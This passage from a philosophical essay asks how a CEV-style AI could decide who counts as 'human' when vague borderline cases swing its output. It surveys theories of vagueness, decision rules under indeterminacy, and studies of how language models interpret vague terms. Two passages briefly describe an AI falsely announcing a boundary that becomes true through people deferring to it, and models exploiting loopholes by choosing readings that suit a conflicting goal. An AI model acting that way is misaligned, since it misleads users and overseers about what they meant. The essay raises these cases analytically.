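The third reason for ignorance is the hardest to overcome. Suppose the AI learns exactly what share of speakers would call a person at each stage human, and the share falls steadily along the row, from 95 percent at stage 2 to 60 percent at stage 5, 45 percent at stage 6 and 25 percent at stage 8. If a majority is enough to make "this person is human" true, the cutoff is stage 5 and policy A wins. If a quarter of speakers is enough, the cutoff is stage 8 and policy B wins. If it takes 95 percent, the cutoff is stage 2 and policy A wins. Even exact percentages don't show which of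 these rules is right.

The orchid example avoids this problem because Kerr and Scharp stipulate that the plant is an orchid. Researchers can also test a plant classifier on specimens whose species they already know to find out how often it is right. They have no known answers to test against for borderline people. Two classifiers might agree about everyone at stages 0 and 11 but place the cutoff differently, one at stage 3 and the other at stage 8. SHAP could explain both results, perhaps equally clearly. A good SHAP explanation might therefore persuade people to accept an answer without giving them any reason to think it is true.

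Still, the AI could learn something useful without finding the exact line. Some stages may seem borderline only because nobody has thought about them. If nearly everyone who learned the details would count people up to stage 6 as human, the AI could reasonably rule out the cutoffs from 0 to 5. All the remaining cutoffs favour B, so it would not matter which of them was correct.

### An AI that moves the line

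If the boundary depends on how people use "human", an AI that influences their use may move it. Kerr and Scharp point out that a botanist who denied that a certain orchid was an orchid would be mistaken, because the meaning of the word depends on the whole field. Their point holds for one botanist, but a system that answered everyone's questions about who is human could change how people in general use the word.

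Suppose the true cutoff is 4 and the AI announces that it is 6. Doctors, courts and parents defer to the AI for years, and eventually their use of the word makes 6 correct. The announcement was false when the AI made it and has since become true, although the AI never discovered anything. The winning policy has also changed from A to B. Alternatively, people might resent the announcement and use the word more strictly, which would move the cutoff the other way.

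Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already settle unclear terms for many people. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives the example of an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts". In 2023 the district had ChatGPT screen the catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand. The paper uses "ambiguity collapse" to mean that a model picks one meaning for a term with several legitimate ones, bypassing the discussion in which people would normally settle the meaning. It uses "ambiguity" broadly, to include vagueness.

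Courts and dictionary editors settle unclear terms as well. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models differ because they do it on a far larger scale, because users tend to treat their answers as final, and because there is usually no procedure for contesting them. One risk they describe is "interpretive lock-in", in which people keep reusing a model's first interpretation until the alternatives disappear. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens. But if it happened to "human", later use of the word would no longer be independent evidence of where the boundary had been. The AI could use only records from before its first answer, but those would contain little about half-artificial people.

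### How language models handle vague words

Researchers have tested current models mainly on legal and practical vocabulary rather than on "human". In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) measure how ambiguous a rule is by how much people disagree when applying it to particular cases. If a share *p* of the verdicts on a case are positive, the case scores 4 × *p* × (1 − *p*), which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. If 27 of 30 people called someone at stage 2 human, that case would score 0.36, and if 15 of 30 called Vera human, hers would score 1.

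Dong and colleagues wrote 20 university policies on free speech and asked American adults to apply them to 20 real campus controversies, with 30 people judging each policy. They also had a language model play raters with different backgrounds. The ambiguity scores from these simulated raters correlated moderately with the human scores (0.48). Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much worse. For a further set of policies, some of them designed to sound clearer than they were, the direct ratings were nearly the reverse of the intended order. An AI might use simulated raters to estimate which cases of "human" are borderline, but this would not show it where among them the boundary falls.

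Different models also give conflicting judgments about rules written for AI systems. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Luxi He and colleagues had five models judge whether responses complied with such rules. For 20 of the rules, the five failed to agree in more than half of the scenarios. For a rule about showing "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they failed to agree in more than 85 percent. The disagreement may have come from "solely" and "benefit" rather than "humanity", since those words are also open to dispute. But the rule is worryingly similar to the one that CEV's designers would have to write.

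Some American lawyers have made an argument like Kerr and Scharp's. Judge Kevin Newsom suggested in 2024 that models could help courts find the ordinary meaning of words such as "landscaping", because they learn from a wide range of everyday writing. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 15 models, using 138 insurance disputes, such as whether a satellite navigation system counts as a car "accessory". They worded each question in nine ways that called for equivalent answers. The model gave the same verdict all nine times in only 9 of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute. With the simplest wording, three models gave the same verdict for all 138 disputes. GPT-4 matched people best. Its outputs predicted the majority view 83 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for a program that always answered "covered".

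These were older models, and many had little training beyond predicting text. *Speaking of Language* (2026), an overview of research on how models handle language about language, cites a later experiment by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider. They found that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, are less sensitive to wording but can still differ from the human consensus. The overview also distinguishes learning how people use words from being able to describe that use when asked. Purushothama and colleagues suspect that models' answers about meaning draw more on what people say about words than on how people use them. If so, a model could be trained on all the data that Kerr and Scharp have in mind and still give a poor answer about Vera.

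Models that agree with one another may still be wrong about what people think. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models and 500 people about 25 vague legal quantities, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half of the people gave a "reasonable" amount and the rest an "ideal" one, while each model gave a reasonable amount 20 times per question. The models' answers often fell within the human range but were usually much closer together. Most models gave 24 hours for the landlord, as if the law had a fixed rule. Their answers clustered around 5 percent for the share of profits that a carmaker should spend on extra safety features, while the median human answer was 15 percent.

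Patel and colleagues suggest that models converge partly because they learn from overlapping data in similar ways. If several models gave an AI the same cutoff for "human", their agreement would therefore be weaker evidence than it seemed. *The Generative Reasonable Person*, a 2025 study of legal judgements, found that models usually got the direction of people's judgements right but often exaggerated or shrank the size of the effects. Such errors matter more for a cutoff than for a rough comparison. A model could correctly rank someone at stage 7 as less clearly human than Vera and still be unable to locate the line.

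A single model can give the same answer every time without making fine distinctions between words, so repeatability doesn't show that it has found a word's exact meaning. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, ran Claude Haiku 4.5 6,620 times to test ten words for degrees of change. One instruction was that architects should spend "slightly" more time on innovation, and the model had to turn this into a percentage. With the randomness setting at zero, "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" each produced 50 percent in all 30 runs, while "moderately" typically produced a lower figure, 45 percent. When the instruction also gave the current percentage, the choice of word often made little difference. Starting from 75 percent, all ten words typically led to 80.

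A future AI might be far more consistent and put the last human stage at 6 however anyone phrased the question. It would need this consistency to know the boundary, but another AI might just as consistently answer 3. For an epistemicist, the first AI knows the answer only if 6 is correct and the AI would not easily have answered 6 if the boundary had been elsewhere. Researchers could test part of this by giving the AI records in which people use "human" more strictly and checking whether its answer changes. But they couldn't tell whether the answer had changed by the right amount without knowing how people's use of a word determines its boundary.

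Perhaps a very capable AI could also work out the rule that turns facts about use into a boundary. People would then need a different explanation from the one Kerr and Scharp's button provides. They would need an argument for the rule, not just a list of the features that counted for or against Vera, and they should check that argument carefully. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, found that some models understood what a user meant by an ambiguous request and still chose a reading that suited a conflicting goal. If the AI has no such argument, what it learns about use can at most change the credences in its expected-loss calculation.

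## If "human" is unsettled between many sharp definitions, what is true of the base?

Epistemicists treat the eleven cutoffs as rival guesses about one hidden fact. Supervaluationists think there is no such fact. They hold that all eleven are acceptable ways of making "human" precise, and that our use of the word gives no reason to prefer one over the others. "Vera is human" is then neither true nor false, so even an AI with a record of everything people have ever said would not find an answer.

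Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, worked out the theory in detail. Keefe (2000) defended it in *Theories of Vagueness*, the first book to do so at length according to Weatherson's 2003 review. Fine describes vagueness as a deficiency of meaning. Suppose the word "nice" is introduced for numbers with only two rules: every number above 15 is nice, and no number below 13 is. The rules do not cover 13, 14 or 15. Fine thinks "14 is nice" has a truth-value gap, meaning it is neither true nor false, whereas Williamson's default to falsity would make all three numbers not nice. People could close the gap by adding a rule, and everything they had already truly said with the word would still be true.

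### Which sharp definitions are acceptable?

A precisification is a way of making a vague word sharp, and it is admissible only if it "coheres with uncontroversial truths" about the word, in Mahtani's phrase. A definition of "human" that left out an unenhanced person, or included someone at stage 11, would fail this test.

A definition can classify every clear case correctly and still be inadmissible. Suppose one counts borderline people as human if they were born on a Tuesday. It classifies everyone at stages 0 and 11 correctly, but it can separate the two people at stage 6, who are in the same condition. Such a definition breaks what Fine calls penumbral connections, which are logical relations between statements that may have no truth value of their own. Some concern a single word. For example, if Herbert is bald, so is anyone with fewer hairs. Others connect two words. A blob on the border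 between pink and red can be counted as either, but no admissible precisification counts it as both. Similarly, if "human" and "machine" exclude each other, a precisification that counts Vera as human must not also count her as a machine.

If each of the 20 borderline people could be in or out independently, there would be 2²⁰ possible bases, more than a million. Two connections reduce this to the eleven in the voting table: people at the same stage are either all human or all not, and if a more enhanced person is human, so is everyone less enhanced.

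Fine also uses penumbral connections to argue against a simpler theory, which adds "indefinite" as a third truth value and works out the value of a compound statement from the values of its parts. Suppose the person at stage 7 is Omar. "Vera is human" and "Omar is human" are both indefinite, and so are their negations. But "Omar is human and Vera is not" is plainly false, since Omar is more enhanced than Vera, while "Vera is human and Omar is not" is indefinite. Both statements join two indefinite parts with "and", so the simpler theory has to give them the same value. A supervaluationist can distinguish them, because the first is false at every cutoff and the second is true at cutoff 6.

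### What the AI can truly say

On Fine's theory, a statement is true or false only if all the admissible precisifications agree about it. The idea is that "truth is secured if it does not turn on what one means". If the eleven cutoffs are the admissible ones, the voting example comes out like this:

| Statement | Cutoffs at which it holds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at stage 0 is human | 0 to 10 | True |
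| Someone at stage 11 is human | None | False |
| Vera is human | 6 to 10 | Neither |
| Stage 4 is the last human stage | 4 | Neither |
| Some stage is the last human one | 0 to 10 | True |
| A is the correct output | 0 to 5 | Neither |
| Either A or B is the correct output | 0 to 10 | True |
| B is the correct output if and only if Vera is human | 0 to 10 | True |

Supervaluationists often add the word "determinately" to the language (Fine writes "definitely"). "Determinately, Vera is human" is true if "Vera is human" holds on every admissible precisification, and false otherwise. A person is a borderline case if she is neither determinately human nor determinately not human. So the 101 unenhanced people are determinately in the extrapolation base, and the 20 people at stages 1 to 10 are neither determinately in nor determinately out. The theory gives all 20 the same status, even though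 someone at stage 1 counts as human at ten of the eleven cutoffs and someone at stage 10 at only one.

"A is the correct output" and "B is the correct output" also lack truth values. The epistemicist AI may pick the wrong policy without knowing it, but here neither policy is right or wrong, so the AI needs a further rule for acting when admissible definitions disagree. It can still say what the disagreement depends on, because B wins at exactly those cutoffs that include Vera.

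### Outputs that hold on every definition

Now suppose that 70 of the unenhanced people favour A and 31 favour B, while the 20 borderline people all still favour B. A wins by 70 to 31 at cutoff 0, and by 70 to 51 at cutoff 10, where every borderline person has a vote. It also wins at every cutoff in between, so "A is the correct output" is true. The word "human" is as vague as before, but Varzi (2007) says in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics* that in such cases the lack of precision "turns out to be immaterial". Similarly, Williams (2011) says in *Classicism and Indeterminacy* that if every way of sharpening the language recommends the same act, then that act is definitely the best one.

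The AI can therefore choose A without deciding whether Vera is human. It may not need to know what the borderline people want either. If one policy's lead among the clear cases is larger than the number of borderline people, no definition could reverse the result. The new vote passes this test, with a lead of 39 and 20 borderline people, but the original vote fails it, with a lead of 11. The test works even if the designers have misjudged the penumbral connections, because with a lead of 39, A would win on all of the million-odd bases.

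CEV's own test of agreement is harder to satisfy than a majority vote. Suppose again that the AI may act on a wish only if 95 percent of the base share it, and that all 101 unenhanced people share a wish that the 20 borderline people oppose. The share is 100 percent at cutoff 0, but falls below 95 percent at cutoff 3 and to 83 percent at cutoff 10. "The AI may act on this wish" therefore has no truth value, even though everyone who is clearly human shares the wish. A high threshold protects minorities, but it also makes the AI's permission to act depend more often on who counts as human.

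### Who decides what is admissible?

All of this depends on which definitions are admissible, and supervaluationists say little about that. Fine officially treats admissibility as a basic, undefined notion. Weatherson notes that Keefe says little more than that admissible definitions must respect penumbral connections and that "admissible" is itself vague. According to Varzi, Michael Dummett thought that deciding which definitions are admissible was where the "hard work" began for anyone explaining the meanings of particular words.

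Williams's handbook chapter gives the most natural answer, which is that speakers unintentionally decide which interpretations of a word are acceptable. They have conventions for applying the word to clear cases and withholding it from clear non-cases. They also have more complex conventions, such as that anyone with less hair than a bald man is bald. Together these conventions narrow down the acceptable interpretations without reducing them to one. An AI would learn about the conventions for "human" from how people use the word, as it would under epistemicism. Weatherson points out that supervaluationists have no better theory of how use selects a range of definitions than epistemicists have of how it selects a single one.

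But usage may not need to determine as much if it only has to select a range of definitions. In the imaginary survey, 60 percent of speakers would call someone at stage 5 human and 45 percent would say this of Vera. An epistemicist AI had to know what share of speakers fixes the boundary, because different shares put it in different places. Suppose instead that a person is a clear case, one way or the other, if a large enough share of speakers agree about her, and that the 55 percent who would not call Vera human would call her not human. Then any threshold above 55 percent makes Vera borderline, so "A is the correct output" has no truth value whether the threshold is 60, 75 or 95 percent. The AI would still need some reason to think that the threshold is above 55 percent, but it would not need the exact figure.

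Someone who wanted a particular output could try to get it by adding principles to the list of uncontroversial truths. If the designers included "nobody with a mostly artificial brain is human", and this ruled out cutoffs from 6 upwards, A would become the correct output. If they included "anyone who still thinks and feels like an ordinary person is human", and this ruled out cutoffs below 6, B would become the correct output. Many people would dispute either principle, so neither belongs on the list. Under Mahtani's condition, such a dispute is a reason to keep the definitions that violate the principle.

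It is less clear how to treat the principle that one tiny replacement never turns a human into something else. This is the second premise of the sorites argument, and most people would call it obvious. Yet every sharp definition breaks it, so if admissible definitions had to respect it, there would be none. Varzi discusses an objection of this kind that David Sanford raised in 1976 and Jerry Fodor and Ernie LePore later revived. They ask how precise versions of "small", which have no borderline cases, can tell us what is true in ordinary English when having such cases is part of the word's meaning. Vann McGee and Brian McLaughlin reply that an admissible interpretation does not have to reflect every aspect of a word's meaning. Fine answers that the ways we could make a word more precise are already part of its meaning, so anyone who studies them is still studying the ordinary word.

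These replies show that the method is coherent, but they don't provide a rule for deciding which obvious-sounding principles a definition may break. An AI could not work this out just by asking people which principles they accept, because many would accept the one that leads to the paradox.

### A last human stage, but no particular one

Supervaluationists reject that principle because it is false at every cutoff. At cutoff 4, for example, stage 4 is human and stage 5 is not. The sorites argument therefore has a false premise, and "some stage is the last human one" is true, as the epistemicist says. But no statement of the form "stage *n* is the last human one" is true. For any *n* from 0 to 10, the statement holds at only one of the eleven cutoffs.

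Fine has two explanations for why the false premise looks so plausible. The first is that any particular cutoff seems arbitrary, which has nothing to do with vagueness. It also seems arbitrary that one more straw should break a camel's back, yet if enough straws will break it, one of them must. The second is that people expect a true claim about "some stage" to be true because of one particular stage, but here the stage that makes it true varies with the sharp definition.

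Many critics think this is not really an answer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, the supervaluationist says that there is a threshold and, when pressed, adds that she doesn't mean there really is one. The same problem affects "or", since "Either A or B is the correct output" is true even though neither half is. Varzi notes that Jamie Tappenden calls this complaint the objection from upper-case letters, because the critic insists that EITHER one OR the other must be true.

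Fine compares vagueness with ambiguity. Suppose John has gone fishing, and someone says, "Either John went to the bank or he didn't." This is true whether "bank" means a riverside or a place that keeps money, so the speaker need not say which she meant. "John went to the bank" is true on only one of these readings, so it is not true without qualification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a rejoinder by Michael Tye: an ambiguous sentence does not have a truth value now just because it would have one if somebody had disambiguated it. Fine himself does not think that vagueness is just like ambiguity. He compares an ambiguous sentence to several pictures on top of one another, and a vague one to a single unfinished picture with notes in the margin about how to complete it.

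A better defence is that the critic's own view of "or" is hard to accept. "Vera is human or Vera is human" means the same as "Vera is human", so it should have no truth value, while "Vera is human or Vera is not human" seems true. Both sentences join two parts that lack truth values, so they could not differ if the status of the parts always fixed the status of the whole. Anyone who accepts both the truth of the second sentence and truth-value gaps must therefore accept that some "or" statements are true without having a true part. The critic's complaint still matters in practice for the AI, because a theory can guarantee that one of the two policies is the correct output without supplying one to return.

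Fine has since changed his mind about part of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 2020 that a case is borderline only in relation to a range of others. He now denies the long statement "stage 1 is human or not, and stage 2 is human or not, and so on", because it implies a sharp cutoff somewhere in the row. Williamson objects that the logic Fine needs for this rejects too many harmless inferences.

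The theory also conflicts with Williamson's principle that "Vera is human" is true if and only if Vera is human. Supervaluationists accept that Vera either is human or is not. With this principle and its counterpart for "Vera is not human", it follows that one of the two sentences is true, but the theory says that neither is true if Vera is a borderline case. Keefe gives up the principle but, following Bas van Fraassen, keeps a weaker version, on which each side follows from the other.

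Williams describes a different solution, which keeps the principle. On this view, exactly one of the sharp definitions is right, but it is indeterminate which, and "true" is unsettled in the same way as "human". Bivalence then holds, and being true on every precisification amounts to being determinately true. The view resembles epistemicism, except that its defenders deny that the indeterminacy is a kind of ignorance. "A is the correct output" would be either true or false, though not determinately either, so the view would not help the AI choose an output.

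### Reasoning with "determinately"

Supervaluationists often say they keep classical logic, and every classical logical truth is true on all precisifications. But some familiar patterns of reasoning can fail once the language includes "determinately". On the usual account, an argument is valid if its conclusion is true on every precisification whenever its premises are. By this standard, "Vera is determinately human" follows from "Vera is human", because if Vera is human on every precisification, she is also determinately human on every precisification.

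Classical logicians accept contraposition, the rule that if one statement follows from another, then the negation of the second follows from the negation of the first. An AI could therefore infer "Vera is not human" from "Vera is not determinately human". But Vera is a borderline case, so the premise is true and the conclusion is not. Applying this reasoning to all 20 borderline people would remove them from the base merely because they are borderline, and A would win.

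Varzi lists three more rules that fail, following objections by Williamson:

- **Conditional proof** turns "this follows from that" into an "if" statement. It would give "if Vera is human, she is determinately human", which is false at cutoff 8, where she is human but not determinately so.
- **Proof by cases** says that if something follows from each of two statements, it follows from "one or the other". "It is determinate whether Vera is human" follows from "Vera is human" and also from "Vera is not human". Since she is one or the other, the rule would show that she isn't borderline.
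- **Indirect proof** rejects an assumption that leads to a contradiction. "Vera is human but not determinately human" leads to one, yet its negation is not true, because the assumption holds at cutoff 8.

Keefe replies that the rules fail only with "determinately" and similar expressions, and she offers weaker replacements. Her version of contraposition lets the AI infer only that the first statement is not determinately true, so from "Vera is not determinately human" it gets the same statement back, which is harmless. Weatherson objects that Keefe's rules are too weak. With them alone, one cannot even prove "if *p*, then *p*". One could keep the old rules for arguments without "determinately" and use Keefe's for the rest, but Varzi isn't sure this would work.

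Varzi would rather change the definition of validity. He counts an argument as valid if, on each precisification taken separately, the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. "Vera is human" then no longer entails "Vera is determinately human", because cutoff 8 is a counterexample, and all four classical rules hold again. Williamson objects that supervaluationists who say this are disloyal to their own theory, since truth on all precisifications no longer plays any part in validity. Varzi thinks this is unfair, because people often need to reason from premises that have no truth value.

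An AI would need to do this all the time. It might reason, "Suppose Vera is human. Then so is everyone at stages 1 to 5, the base has at least 113 members, and B wins." The supposition is not true, but the AI has to know what follows from it. Varzi's definition seems better for this purpose, and it also prevents the AI from excluding people just because they are borderline.

### Both human and not human

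Competent speakers would not accept one of the sentences "Vera is human" and "Vera is not human" and reject the other. In a survey of subvaluationism, Cobreros (2013) points out that this fits two theories, one on which neither sentence is true and one on which both are. Subvaluationists say that both are. They count a statement as true if it is true on at least one admissible precisification, and false if it is false on at least one. Where supervaluationists find a truth-value gap, subvaluationists find a glut, a statement that is both true and false. In *Paraconsistent Vagueness*, Hyde and Colyvan (2008) explain that if something is a borderline case of redness, it is true that it is red and also true that it is not.

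Subvaluationists accept "Vera is human" and "Vera is not human" separately, but they reject "Vera is both human and not human" because it is false at every cutoff. This makes their view less strange than it sounds. Supervaluationists have a similar difficulty with "or", since they accept "Vera is human or not human" without accepting either half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports experiments in which people said "both" about borderline cases as readily as "neither".

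Subvaluationists answer the sorites in two ways, depending on its form. The single premise that every step preserves humanity is false at every cutoff, as before. If the argument instead lists the steps one at a time, each step is true. "If stage 10 is human, so is stage 11" holds at cutoffs 0 to 9, because stage 10 is not human there, and "stage 10 is human" holds at cutoff 10. But "stage 11 is human" holds at no cutoff. So the argument fails at its last step, and subvaluationists have to give up *modus ponens*, the rule that allows us to infer *q* from "if *p*, then *q*" and *p*.

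Keefe thinks it is unattractive to give two answers to one paradox. Cobreros replies that supervaluationists have a similar mismatch, since they accept that there is a last human stage but do not accept any of the candidates. He also sees an advantage in the second answer, which says that each small step looks true because it is true. Still, *modus ponens* is a lot to give up, especially for a machine that has to apply rules to cases.

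With the original vote, a subvaluationist AI would conclude that A is the correct output, and would also conclude that A is not the correct output. It would draw the same two conclusions about B. With the vote of 70 to 31, "A is the correct output" is true at every cutoff, so both theories count it as true and not false.

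## How should the AI choose when the definitions disagree about the outcome?

In the original vote, policy A wins at cutoffs 0 to 5 and policy B at cutoffs 6 to 10. A supervaluationist holds that nothing makes either one the correct output, but the AI still has to do something. In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, Williams (2014) develops a theory of how to choose in such cases. His main example is whether a person survives, because people care a great deal about their own survival, whereas little depends on whether a man is bald.

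### Alpha and the cabinet

Williams imagines a man named Alpha who is about to enter the Cabinet, a machine borrowed from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. The machine alters Alpha just enough to make his survival a borderline case, perhaps by erasing some of his memories and plans. The person who comes out is called Omega, and it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha.

Before Alpha enters the Cabinet, a broker offers him a deal. If he pays about 100 dollars now, Omega will receive thousands. Alpha is entirely selfish, but he cares about his own future. He would invest at once if he were sure that he would be Omega, and would spend the money on a few last nights of partying if he were sure that he wouldn't. Williams counts Alpha's life up to the Cabinet as −100. Further years of life add 100, riches add 100 and the party adds 10.

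| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

If the machine instead works by chance, half the time Alpha passes through unharmed, and half the time it destroys him and builds somebody else. Investing is then worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0 on average, and rejecting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, so Alpha should invest.

With the Cabinet itself, Alpha has no probabilities to multiply by. He may know exactly what the machine will do to every particle of his body, but he still can't work out from this which column to use. An epistemicist would say that one column is correct and would average over the two, as the AI did earlier with an unknown cutoff. But Williams is writing for people who think there is no hidden fact to be uncertain about.

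Williams imagines the Cabinet's makers offering Alpha the deal many times, wiping his memory after each offer and sometimes changing the prize. Alpha might always invest, always refuse, or invest only when the prize is above a fixed level. Or he might be inconstant, sometimes accepting and sometimes refusing exactly the same deal. Williams develops this last response.

If Alpha always refuses to invest, however large the prize, he gives Omega's welfare no weight. A selfish man should do that only if Omega is somebody else, and whether he is somebody else is supposed to be indeterminate. If Alpha always invests, he makes the opposite mistake. Similarly, an AI that ignored borderline people whatever was at stake would be treating them as clearly not human.

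A fixed threshold seems more sensible, because it lets the size of the prize matter. Williams thinks the best explanation of such a threshold is either ordinary uncertainty or degrees of truth, so anyone who rejects both should reject the threshold too. For this argument, an earlier draft, *Decision making under indeterminacy* (Williams 2013), relies on the premise that every statement, even an indeterminate one, is true or false. Supervaluationists who believe in truth-value gaps deny this, so they would need a different argument. In the published paper, Williams claims only to show how inconstancy could be rational, not to prove that it is right.

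### Beliefs and values at each cutoff

Williams works out what Alpha should believe on each precisification separately. If Alpha is certain to enter the Cabinet, he should be certain of surviving on the precisifications where he is Omega, and certain of not surviving on the others. If he thinks there is an even chance that the whole affair is a bad dream, he should be certain of surviving on the first kind and half confident on the second. In general:

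belief in a statement at a precisification = the sum, over all possible situations, of (credence in the situation) × (1 if the statement is true there on that precisification, 0 if it is false)

Suppose an unclear medical record leaves the AI half confident that a patient is at stage 3 and half confident that she is at stage 7. Its belief that she is human should be 0 at cutoffs 0 to 2, 0.5 at cutoffs 3 to 6, and 1 at cutoffs 7 to 10. The AI keeps all three figures instead of averaging them. A belief of 0.75 would be wrong at every cutoff, and Williams concludes from a similar case that such compromise beliefs are definitely wrong.

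The AI's values also depend on the cutoff. The AI is supposed to do what humans want, so it should value A more highly at cutoff 4 and B more highly at cutoff 8. Each cutoff therefore comes with a full set of beliefs and values, and we can use ordinary decision theory to find the best option at that cutoff. The AI still needs a way to get from these eleven answers to one action.

### Caprice and Randomize

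One rule, which Brian Weatherson named Caprice, permits an option if and only if it is best on at least one precisification. Under this rule, Alpha may invest or refuse, and the AI may choose A or B. With the vote of 70 to 31, the AI may choose only A.

Caprice lets the agent pick among the permitted options in any way. An AI could side with the unenhanced in every close case, or follow its builders' instruction to choose whichever policy they preferred, and still obey the rule. Williams adds a second rule, Randomize, because he wants a theory that requires inconstancy rather than just allowing it. The agent must choose at random, giving each option a probability equal to the share of precisifications on which it is best. If the eleven cutoffs have equal weight, the AI picks A with probability 6/11 and B with probability 5/11.

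Randomize would make it harder for the builders to get the outcome they want by picking a cutoff, but they could still try to influence the weights. For example, giving more weight to low cutoffs would raise the chance of A. Williams takes the weights as given, so the AI would have to get them from somewhere else, just as the epistemicist AI needed credences.

More worryingly, the harm from a wrong choice makes no difference under Randomize. The epistemicist AI switched to B when wrongly choosing A did three times as much harm as wrongly choosing B. Under Randomize, the chance of choosing A stays at 6/11 even if wrongly choosing A would be a thousand times worse, because choosing A is not a mistake at cutoffs 0 to 5.

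### Why the theory forbids compromise

Williams describes doctors with a patient who is borderline between life and death. An excellent but expensive treatment is best if the patient is alive, and no treatment is best if the patient is dead. There is also a cheap, mediocre treatment. If the doctors simply didn't know whether the patient was alive, the cheap treatment could easily be the best choice, since it might help and would waste little. But if it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive, then on Williams's theory the doctors may not choose the cheap treatment, because it is not best on any precisification of "alive". They have to choose arbitrarily between the expensive treatment and none.

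This follows from what Williams calls negative dominance, the principle that an option is wrong if it is wrong on every precisification. Similar reasoning fails under ordinary uncertainty. Suppose ten miners are all in one of two shafts, a flood is coming, and nobody knows which shaft they are in. Blocking the right shaft saves everyone, blocking the wrong one kills everyone, and doing nothing drowns one miner. Doing nothing is second best wherever the miners are, yet it is clearly the responsible choice. Williams agrees that the reasoning fails for the miners, because there is a fact about where they are, but he thinks it is sound when there is no such fact.

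The AI might also have a middle course. Let policy C be a small, reversible trial, with these values:

| | Cutoffs 0 to 5 | Cutoffs 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 8 | 8 |

An epistemicist AI with equal credences would expect about 5.5 from A, 4.5 from B and 8 from C, so it would choose C, the trial. Caprice forbids C because C is not the best option under any definition. This is a serious objection to using Caprice here, since C gets most of the available benefit under every definition.

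Under a more cautious rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi, an agent first works out which options are permissible and then, roughly, chooses the one whose worst outcome is least bad. Alpha would refuse the broker, since −90 is better than −100. If wrongly choosing A is the worse mistake, the AI would choose B. Levi's rule takes account of the stakes, but an agent who followed it would no longer be inconstant.

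The first step of Levi's rule determines whether it can select C. Levi requires anyone who is open to two assignments of probability to be open to every mixture of them as well. An equal mixture gives A and B the same chance of being correct, which makes C worth 8 and A and B worth 5 each. C is therefore permissible, and the AI would choose it because its worst outcome is 8. Williams thinks it would be ad hoc to require mixtures when the agent's uncertainty comes from indeterminacy. His view is understandable, since every cutoff either includes Vera or excludes her. He suggests that Levi's second step might still tell us how to avoid being reckless, even if rationality doesn't require it. An AI that used the second step without requiring mixtures could choose cautiously between A and B, but it could not choose C.

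### Improving one option slightly

The philosopher Ruth Chang has a test that helps distinguish indeterminacy from a tie, which is to improve one option slightly and see whether the choice becomes easy. Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, illustrates it with someone who can donate by Visa or Mastercard and has no reason to prefer either. If Visa then adds half a percent to the donation, the donor should obviously use Visa. But when someone is choosing whether to give a box of goods to an arts charity or a homeless charity, making the gift to the arts slightly larger does not make the choice easy.

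Williams explains this by supposing that the relative importance of art and relief from suffering is indeterminate. Say the gift would do 20 units of good for the arts or 25 units for the homeless, and the admissible weights for the arts run from 0.4 to 0.6. At 0.4, the arts charity scores 20 × 0.4 = 8 and the homeless charity scores 25 × 0.6 = 15. At 0.6, the scores are 12 and 10. Adding 1 to the arts charity's score makes them 9 against 15 and 13 against 10, so which charity is better still depends on the weight chosen.

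The same test separates an epistemicist AI from one that follows Williams. Suppose wrongly choosing A carries a loss of 6 and wrongly choosing B a loss of 5. For an epistemicist AI with equal credence in each cutoff, A has an expected loss of 6 × 5/11 = 30/11 and B has an expected loss of 5 × 6/11 = 30/11, so the two policies tie. If A then gains a benefit of 0.1 at every cutoff, the epistemicist AI must choose A. For the AI that follows Williams, B is still better at cutoffs 6 to 10, by 5.9 instead of 6, so both policies remain permissible and the chance of A is still 6/11. Only a benefit of more than 6 would make A best at every cutoff.

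However, the test distinguishes indeterminacy from uncertainty only when the uncertainty involves exact probabilities. A benefit of 0.1 could also make no difference to an AI that thought a range of credences was reasonable. The trial policy is a better test in this respect, because either kind of uncertainty can justify the policy but indeterminacy, on Williams's theory, cannot.

### Making later choices fit earlier ones

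Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker returns before Alpha enters the Cabinet. The broker will give back half the money, enough for a mediocre party worth 5, if Alpha cancels Omega's payment. Cancelling is worth +5 if Alpha is Omega and −95 if he is not, while keeping the investment is worth +100 or −100 respectively. Cancelling is best if Alpha is not Omega, so Caprice seems to permit it. But if Alpha had refused the first offer, he would have had +10 or −90, so investing and then cancelling leaves him 5 worse off either way. If he made the two choices at random, independently and at even odds, he would invest and then cancel a quarter of the time.

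Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, raised a similar problem for anyone with a range of probabilities. One bet pays $15 if a hypothesis is true and costs $10 if it is false, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, but someone with a wide enough range could apparently refuse them one after the other. Elga concludes that perfectly rational agents always have exact probabilities. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that people with imprecise probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, finds an acceptable rule that solves Elga's puzzle, then constructs a more elaborate puzzle that is harder to solve.

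Williams solves the broker's version with a kind of scoreboard that at first lists every precisification. After each action, the agent crosses off the precisifications on which that action was not permissible and uses only the rest from then on. Once Alpha has invested, only precisifications on which he is Omega remain, and on those he should not cancel.

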